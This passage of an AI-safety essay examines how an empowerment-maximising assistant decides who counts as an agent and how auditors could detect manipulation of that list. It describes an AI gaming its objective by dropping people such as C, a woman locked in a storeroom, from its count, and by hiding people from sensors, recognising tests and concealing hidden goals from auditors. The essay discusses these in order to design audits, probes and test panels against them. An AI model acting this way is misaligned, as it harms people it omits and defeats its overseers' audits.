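Cannell would probably accept some unnecessary entries on the list. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he expects wider conceptions of agency to be more robust in the long term, but he doesn't argue for this. The best argument for his claim is that a wide list gives the AI fewer exclusions to exploit. If the detector counts everything that might be an agent, sitting still or failing to sign in won't take C off the list. A person who changes a lot is also more likely to stay on it.

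The drawback is clear when many entries can't benefit from help. Suppose a wide detector adds 1,000 entities whose empowerment stays at 0 bits whatever the assistant does. The table shows how much each score rises when C's empowerment goes from 0 to 2 bits.

| Rule | Only A, B and C | With 1,000 more at 0 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Minimum | 2 | 0 |
| P | 1.14 | 0.001 |

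Under P, the tally drops from 1.375 to 0.625 without the extra entries, and from 1,001.375 to 1,000.625 with them. The change is 0.75 in both cases, but P depends on the ratio.

One might reply that freeing C is still better than leaving her. That is true, and one of the axioms of Heitzig and Potham guarantees it, because entities whose power doesn't change can't affect the ranking. But their AI uses soft maximisation. In the 2026 version, it selects each action with a probability proportional to

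2^(βQ)

where Q is the long-term score it expects from the action, in bits. Suppose that β is 5, the other constants are 1, and the assistant can only free C or leave her, with nothing to follow. With three entries on the list, it frees her 98% of the time. With 1,003, it frees her 50.1% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Making β about 1,000 times larger would restore the original odds. But it would also bring the AI close to full maximisation whenever the differences in score were larger, which would defeat the purpose.

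If the added entities can gain power, the assistant also has a reason to help them instead of C. Giving each of the thousand entities 1 bit would raise P by about 1, roughly a thousand times as much as freeing C would. If the entities were thermostats and a software update could give each one a second setting, the assistant would do better by its objective to update them before freeing C.

A wide list also gives the assistant more to gain from excluding entities, if it ever finds a way to do so. Dropping all 1,000 entities would raise P by 9.5. A wide list therefore helps when its width makes it hard to change, but including many doubtful cases may have the opposite effect.

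Cannell's claim is therefore plausible for a list that errs towards including people, such as infants, visitors and those who sit still, but much weaker for one that also includes every lift and thermostat. Designers could compromise by giving doubtful entities small, fixed weights. With a weight of 0.001 each, the thousand entities add only 1 to the tally, and freeing C raises P by 0.55, about half the original gain. Training must not be able to change these weights, or the score will affect them too.

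Alternatively, designers could use a narrow list as the goal and a wide one as a limit. Heitzig and Potham mention that their long-term measure could be used as a constraint, for example by forbidding actions that lower it, but warn that this might rule out every action. An assistant could maximise power for the people in the building without lowering P for a wider group that includes the guide dog and the thermostats. But it could then offset the dog's losses by giving the thermostats more settings. A separate limit for each entity would prevent this, but would be harder to satisfy.

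### Fixed, frozen and updating detectors

The next table compares the three basic arrangements without the extra protections. "Fixed list" means a list of names unless the table mentions a rule.

| Route or problem | List or rule that people fix | Frozen learned detector | Updating detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score affects the detector's training | Not possible | Possible until the freeze | Possible throughout |
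| Engineers or the AI choose a detector by its score | Not possible if people write the list without seeing scores | Possible before the freeze | Possible at each update |
| The AI influences labels or answers | Not possible after people fix the list | Not possible after the freeze | Possible |
| The AI changes people or objects | Can't remove a name, but may affect who satisfies a rule | Possible | Possible, though later labels may correct it |
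| The AI hides people from the sensors | Names remain, but power estimates may be wrong | Possible | Possible, and may also distort later training |
| The world model changes | People must match the names to the new model | The detector may fail completely | The detector can adapt if it gets sound labels |
| Newcomers and unforeseen beings appear | Omitted until people revise the list | Recognised only if they resemble the examples | Recognised if someone supplies the right labels |

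No arrangement is best on every row. An updating detector handles newcomers best but gives the assistant the most opportunities to influence it. A list of names with a quick way to add visitors may be enough for an assistant in one building, but a system that constantly meets strangers needs a learned detector. Under P, it would be sensible for engineers to freeze the detector between reviews, use the present list to evaluate every future, and require outside approval for any removal. Under a sum, the approval would have to cover additions. These recommendations follow from the arithmetic and from Everitt and colleagues' analysis, but nobody has tested the combination on an empowerment objective.

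All these designs need someone to settle contested cases. Cannell would leave much of this to the AI's recognition model. In direct learning, the AI also has to find the answer, but from evidence that people provide. Both approaches suit questions of fact, such as whether the shape in the storeroom is a woman or a coat. They work less well for deciding whether the objective ought to include the guide dog, because a better camera can't show that.

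If the assistant is a tool that serves its owner, the owner could decide who is on the list. Yang and colleagues argue against leaving the decision to the owner alone, because personal assistants also affect bystanders who never agreed to it. In the meeting room example, the manager benefits from a list that omits her colleagues. If membership is instead a moral or political question, the decision belongs to a body that represents everyone affected, including people who may be left off the list. Heitzig and Potham don't say who should decide.

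The formula can't replace such a decision. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical model of influence can fit one story in which the influence seems objectionable and another in which it seems desirable. Likewise, deleting a duplicate record with 0 bits and deleting C both raise P by 1.87, and only someone who knows what the entry stands for can tell a correction from an injustice. The strongest case is for giving that decision to people who gain nothing from the score and don't see it before they decide. Under P, anyone whose status is in doubt should stay on the list in the meantime. Someone should also have the job of speaking for people who can't appeal, such as C, who is locked in a storeroom.

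## Auditing who is counted

A rule that keeps C on the list protects her only if the running system follows it, and the score alone can't show whether it does. P may have risen because the assistant unlocked the storeroom, or because the detector mistook C for a coat and stopped counting her. An audit has to distinguish these two causes. Nobody has yet run such an audit on an empowerment objective, so the case for the steps below rests on arithmetic, ordinary statistics and experiments with language models that had other faults.

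### Recording every verdict

An audit needs a log that the assistant can't edit. For each entity, the log should contain the detector's verdict, any weight, the estimated power, how the system groups it with others, and the detector version. It should also keep the detector's input, such as the camera image.

With these records, an auditor can find out why a verdict changed. Suppose the detector counted C on Monday but not on Tuesday, and engineers installed a new version overnight. The auditor runs both versions on both days' images. If the new version misses her in Monday's image, the update is at fault. If the old version misses her in Tuesday's image, the image has changed, perhaps because the assistant dimmed the lights.

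The log should record each café owner's power separately even when the system merges the two into one entry. Otherwise nobody can work out later what the score would have been with two entries. The log should also include the lists the assistant predicted when it made important decisions. The AI that Heitzig and Potham describe plans ahead, so the list it expects in the future can affect what it does today. If on Monday the assistant put off repairing the storeroom lock because it expected the new detector to miss C on Tuesday, Monday's list would look normal.

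People whom the detector never noticed don't appear in the log, so somebody has to find them another way, such as by walking round the building. An inspector who visits a random 30 of 300 rooms each day has a 10% chance of opening the storeroom on any one day and a 90% chance of opening it at least once in 22 days. That would expose a lasting blind spot but would be far too slow for C.

### Separating power from membership

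Suppose B gains a bit while the detector drops C. Their powers, with A's, go from 3, 2 and 0 bits to 3, 3 and 0, but the last no longer counts. P rises by 2.46, from −0.46 to 2. To find out how much of this comes from anyone's power, the auditor recalculates the new score with the old list. With C still on it, P is −0.32, so B's extra bit accounts for a rise of only 0.14. The other 2.32 is the membership effect. In general,

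change from power = P(new powers, old list) − P(old powers, old list)

membership effect = P(new powers, new list) − P(new powers, old list)

The auditor can also change the list before changing the powers. Dropping C from the list while B still has 2 bits raises P by 1.87, and B's extra bit then adds 0.58. B's gain adds more to P in this order because C's term no longer dominates the tally. Neither order is the correct one, so the auditor should report both. The table shows both orders for all four aggregation rules. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

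| Rule | Total change | Powers changed first | List changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | Power 1, membership 0 | Membership 0, power 1 |
| Mean | 1.33 | Power 0.33, membership 1 | Membership 0.83, power 0.5 |
| Minimum | 3 | Power 0, membership 3 | Membership 2, power 1 |
| P | 2.46 | Power 0.14, membership 2.32 | Membership 1.87, power 0.58 |

The order matters most when the assistant harms the person who drops off the list. Suppose C starts with 2 bits instead of 0. The assistant takes both away, the detector drops her, and B gains 1 bit as before, so P rises by 1.32. If the auditor changes the list first, C's loss is never counted, and the change from power is a gain of 0.58. If the auditor changes the powers first, the change from power is a loss of 1, and the membership effect is a gain of 2.32. An audit that changed the list first and reported only the change from power would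 hide C's loss.

To expose the harm, the auditor needs an estimate of C's power after the detector has dropped her, which the rule against silent removal would provide. Without that estimate, the auditor can do the calculation only in the order that hides her loss. Errors in the power estimates also affect the results in both orders. If the system wrongly estimates that C has 10 bits of power while she is in the storeroom, the division will be wrong too.

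A membership effect doesn't prove manipulation. For example, if a visitor with 1 bit joins A, B and C, P falls by 0.45. The auditor has to try to match each large effect, in either direction, with an event such as an arrival, a death or an approved correction, and investigate any that have no such explanation.

### A fixed panel of cases

The cases that a detector has begun to get wrong may not come up on ordinary days in one building, so engineers can keep a set of reference cases and rerun it after every update to the detector, the world model or the cameras. The verdicts in the table assume that the objective is meant to empower people.

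| Case | Verdict | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | Counts | Treating speech or planning as a requirement |
| Sleeping adult | Counts | Treating movement as a requirement |
| Patient in a coma | Counts, though some definitions of agency exclude her | Dropping people who have no power |
| Company | Disputed | Merging its staff, or counting the same control twice |
| Ant colony | Disputed | Switching between one agent and thousands |
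| Thermostat | Doesn't count | Adding devices that have some power |
| Software agent | Disputed | Treating fluent language as sufficient |

Each entry has to describe its case exactly, or the verdict could change depending on how somebody reads the description. Kenton and colleagues count a firm as an agent because it would set different prices if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, so the firm's entry has to state whether it would know. The thermostat's entry has to state whether the case includes the process that created the thermostat.

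For disputed cases, the panel can show whether the detector is consistent but not whether it is right. The auditor can still report how much each verdict changes the score. A patient with 0 bits who shares a list with A and B affects P exactly as C does, so the decision whether to count her changes P by 1.87, far more than most of the help an assistant could give A or B. Such figures show which disputes need to be settled before the score means much.

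Seven stable verdicts are very weak evidence of how often the detector's verdicts flip in general. To estimate that rate, the auditor draws cases at random from those the detector normally handles. If the detector flipped 1% of its verdicts, a sample of 300 would contain no flips only 5% of the time, so after finding none in 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Finding none in seven would only bound the rate below about 35% at the same confidence, even if the seven had been a random sample.

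The bound near 1% applies only to cases like those in the sample, and an assistant that searches for favourable errors will produce unusual cases. The bound can also hold when the detector has dropped a whole group. If infants make up 0.5% of cases, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none, so the detector could have dropped every infant without a single flip in the sample. An audit therefore needs both the random sample and the fixed panel.

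The cases must also be independent. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) worded most of the test questions in six ways and counted the six versions as one case in the statistics, because their answers tend to be correlated. Likewise, if an auditor uses six photographs of each of 50 people, and the detector always judges a person's six photographs alike, the sample contains 50 cases and the bound is about 6%.

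Kaplan also checked the test itself. His questions measured traits such as whether a language model seeks extra resources or accepts being stopped. He first compared two sets of answers from an unchanged model, which should show no difference. He then measured the test's sensitivity by training copies of the model on medical advice, a known share of which was subtly harmful. Engineers could do the same with an agent detector by training a copy on data in which they had marked, say, 5% of seated people as "not an agent". If the panel missed this deliberate fault, its failure to find accidental ones would offer little reassurance.

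In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven traits didn't change even though two of the traits shifted clearly. An audit should therefore report verdicts for each kind of case, since an average would barely change if the AI stopped counting a few infants as agents.

### Do the verdicts follow the score?

A panel shows that verdicts have changed, but not whether the objective influenced the changes. To look for such influence, the auditor calculates how much each change alone adds to the score, then checks whether changes that raise the score are more common than those that don't.

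Every removal raises P, so in this comparison a detector that had merely become stricter would appear to serve the objective. An auditor can learn more from who gets removed. Suppose the detector drops ten of 100 people after an update, and nine of the ten come from the 50 people with the least power. If removals were unrelated to power, nine or more would come from that half less than 1% of the time. An auditor who repeats the check after each of 100 updates should still expect about one such result by chance.

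Even if a detector does miss mostly people with little power, that doesn't show that the empowerment score caused it. Some detectors, such as the goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues, have less evidence to use when a person has little power. They could miss mostly these people even if empowerment played no part in their design.

The engineers can test whether the score is the cause by training a second detector on the same labels, without access to the objective. This detector needs its own features, because those from the assistant's world model may already reflect the score. Training several copies from different random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance. If about nine in ten of the people these copies remove are also from the weaker half, the fault probably lies in the labels or the method, and removing the score from training won't fix it.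 If about five in ten are, the score is the likelier cause. The people missed are equally badly off in both cases, so the engineers should use the comparison to choose a repair, not to decide whether one is needed.

### Changing power and nothing else

Low power goes together with other things, such as sitting still or being alone, so an auditor needs an experiment to separate their effects. The auditor gives the system the same recording of a woman at her desk twice and changes only the record of which doors her badge opens. Her estimated power is 3 bits in one run and 0 in the other. Nothing that bears on whether she is an agent has changed, so the system should give her the same weight in both runs. If her weight is lower in the run with 0 bits, the detector is using power as evidence of agency, or training on the score has had the same effect.

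A detector that counts everything as an agent would pass this test, so the auditor also has to change the evidence while holding power constant, for instance by replacing the woman with a coat on her chair and keeping the badge record the same. This time the verdict should change. A similar pair of tests works for individuation. If the café owners get a larger shared budget and the system then starts to treat them as one agent, it is grouping people by what the grouping is worth.

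These experiments can use recordings and simulations, so nobody has to be confined. However, a simulation tests only the cues its makers included. An assistant might disempower someone in a way that also makes her harder to see, such as by keeping her in a dark room, and a test that kept the image constant would miss that.

Some detectors can't pass this audit. The causal test of agency, for example, uses power as part of its evidence, so the auditor can't change power while holding the evidence constant. This is a good reason not to use such a detector for this objective, even if it works well elsewhere.

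A frozen detector might pass every test of this kind even though the score had shaped it in training. To check for this, engineers can train two detectors with the same labels and the same random starting points, one inside a system that maximises P and the other inside a system that maximises the sum. If the score has no influence, the two should give the same verdicts, apart from chance differences. If the detector trained with P excludes more doubtful cases and the one trained with the sum includes more, training is fitting the list to the objective. This test applies the reasoning of Kenton and colleagues to the training process by changing what a verdict leads to and checking whether the verdict adapts. It requires at least two full training runs, but it comes closer than any other step to testing the main worry directly.

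### Looking inside the model

Some faults may appear inside a model before they affect its verdicts. Kaplan found a clear case in Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model that can reason step by step before it answers. As the share of harmful medical advice in its training grew, measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily, but even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. The answers changed only when the share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the model's answers shifted steadily too.

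He tested two small models and induced the changes deliberately. The other model, which doesn't reason before it answers, showed no such gap. But if a language model decides who counts as an agent, the result is a reason to run the panel with the model's reasoning both on and off. An operator might later shorten the reasoning to save money, and an infant might then drop off the list even though no parameter had changed.

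Reading a model's internal activity is useful only if the auditor knows what to look for. The research closest to "who counts as an agent" concerns animacy, the distinction between living or intentional beings and other things. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) gave four open models pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which "engineer" could complete, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which "storm" could. For each sentence, they compared the model's average preference for nouns for people with that for nouns for inanimate things, using several hundred of each. The models got both sentences right in 45% to 50% of the 9,532 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

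The researchers looked for a *circuit*, the set of internal connections responsible for the distinction, using only pairs that a model got right. They ran the model on the "flooded" sentence but copied in the activity of selected connections from the "inspected" sentence. In Qwen 3 4B, copying 1.74% of the connections was enough to restore at least 85% of the difference between the two. The other models needed 7% to 13%. Disabling the 20 most important connections almost eliminated the distinction in every model, while disabling other groups of 20 had no comparable effect.

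An auditor probably can't rely on watching for when this circuit stops responding to someone like C, because the circuits didn't always work on new text. With new sentences but the same nouns, they chose the right kind of word 95% of the time in GPT-2, 91% in Llama, 70% in Gemma and 33% in Qwen. When the researchers also replaced the nouns with names, the circuits were right 5% to 52% of the time and the complete models 84% to 94%, so the models were evidently using other connections. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found one circuit for animacy, not the only one. Their animate nouns were all words for people, so the study doesn't show how these models represent infants who can't talk, ant colonies or companies.

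A probe, like the small classifiers that Arghal and colleagues trained, can be easier to build than a map of a model's circuits, but it may learn the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control experiment in which probes meant to detect lies were given inserted responses that made no claim. The responses did not differ in honesty, yet the probes still separated models with different instructions. A probe for "agent" could likewise reach high accuracy by detecting that the assistant had been told to watch a room. The badge record intervention would help here too, since an auditor can apply it to the probe's output as well as to the detector's.

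Probes for deception might show whether an assistant is concealing someone it knows about. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained statements that the speaker had reason to believe false. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal. Only one was lying, and the wording of the denials didn't reveal which. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. In the best case, the probes scored a model's real hidden goal as more suspicious than some other goal 99.7% of the time.

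Lie-detection probes detect only statements that the model itself represents as false. If the assistant's world model places C in the storeroom but it reports an empty room, a probe might catch the lie. If training has changed the world model so that it represents C as a coat, a report of a coat matches that model, and even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. The probes also miss statements that are true but misleading, such as "Nobody has signed in to the storeroom" when C is there but hasn't signed in.

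A single probe may also not be enough. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that using one probe for all kinds of deception improved detection by 0.032, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, though tests on artificial data suggested that it is attainable when the kind of deception is known in advance. By analogy, an auditor might do better with separate probes for missed infants and invented agents than with one probe for all errors.

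### Searching for a hidden preference

In an alignment audit, investigators look for an unwanted tendency without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 test models for this, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Two of the behaviours concern who or what matters. One makes a model defend the dignity of inanimate objects more and more insistently as a conversation goes on. The other makes a model care strongly about animals and withhold information that users might need to harm them.

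The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each test model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool, which produced many varied passages for the test model to complete. For models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%.

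Access to the models' internal activity had mixed effects. On models that had learned from written descriptions of their behaviour and had the weaker training against confession, tools with this access raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. Extra evidence could also distract the investigator. It identified the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs by conversation alone, but in only 37 when it also had summaries of conversations from another auditing program. It tended to pursue suspicions from the summaries instead of exploring for itself.

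Auditing a list of agents should be easier in one respect, because the earlier steps supply specific suspicions, such as that the detector drops people who sit still. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion is much easier than thinking of the right one. But the audit may also be harder, because the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* came from narrow, deliberate training, which can leave unusually clear traces. A tendency to leave out weak people that built up over years of small updates might be spread more thinly through the model. The main results also come from a single base model, so the percentages are a better guide to which methods help than to how often a real audit would succeed.

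### Shared blind spots and recognisable tests

The obvious way to check thousands of verdicts on who counts as an agent is to have another AI review them. Kaplan points out that the reviewer needn't be perfect to detect change. An error it makes both before and after an update doesn't affect the comparison, unless the update changes the very cases the reviewer gets wrong. For an agent detector, that exception could be the most important case. If the reviewer also fails to recognise people who sit still in poor light, an update that makes the detector miss more of them won't change the review's results.

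Such overlap is likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A more capable reviewer might therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of them might be mistakes the detector also makes.

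Adding more judges doesn't solve this. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), averaging several judges' scores reduces the errors they disagree on but not the ones they all endorse, and the scores alone don't show which errors those are. The audit therefore needs evidence from outside the panel. The inspector who opens the storeroom door can provide it, and so can people who report that the system has overlooked them, though C could do this only if she had her phone.

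A panel that never changes has a different weakness, because a capable AI may recognise it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve language models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it studied also distinguish tests from real use internally. It mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

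Li and colleagues measured recognition of tests, not changes in behaviour during them. Kaplan looked for a difference in behaviour and found none, since the questions that looked most like tests shifted as much as the others, but he couldn't rule one out. A frozen image classifier has no way to act on recognising a test. The risk is greater if a language model gives the verdicts, or if the assistant can tell when an audit is under way and keeps the corridor lights on until it ends.

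Auditors can make the panel of test cases harder to recognise by mixing them with ordinary cases and replacing some each time, while keeping enough old ones for comparison. They also have to keep the panel away from the engineers who train the detector. If the engineers add every missed case to the training data, the detector will soon get the whole panel right, but it may still miss a sleeping adult who isn't in the panel and put that person at risk.
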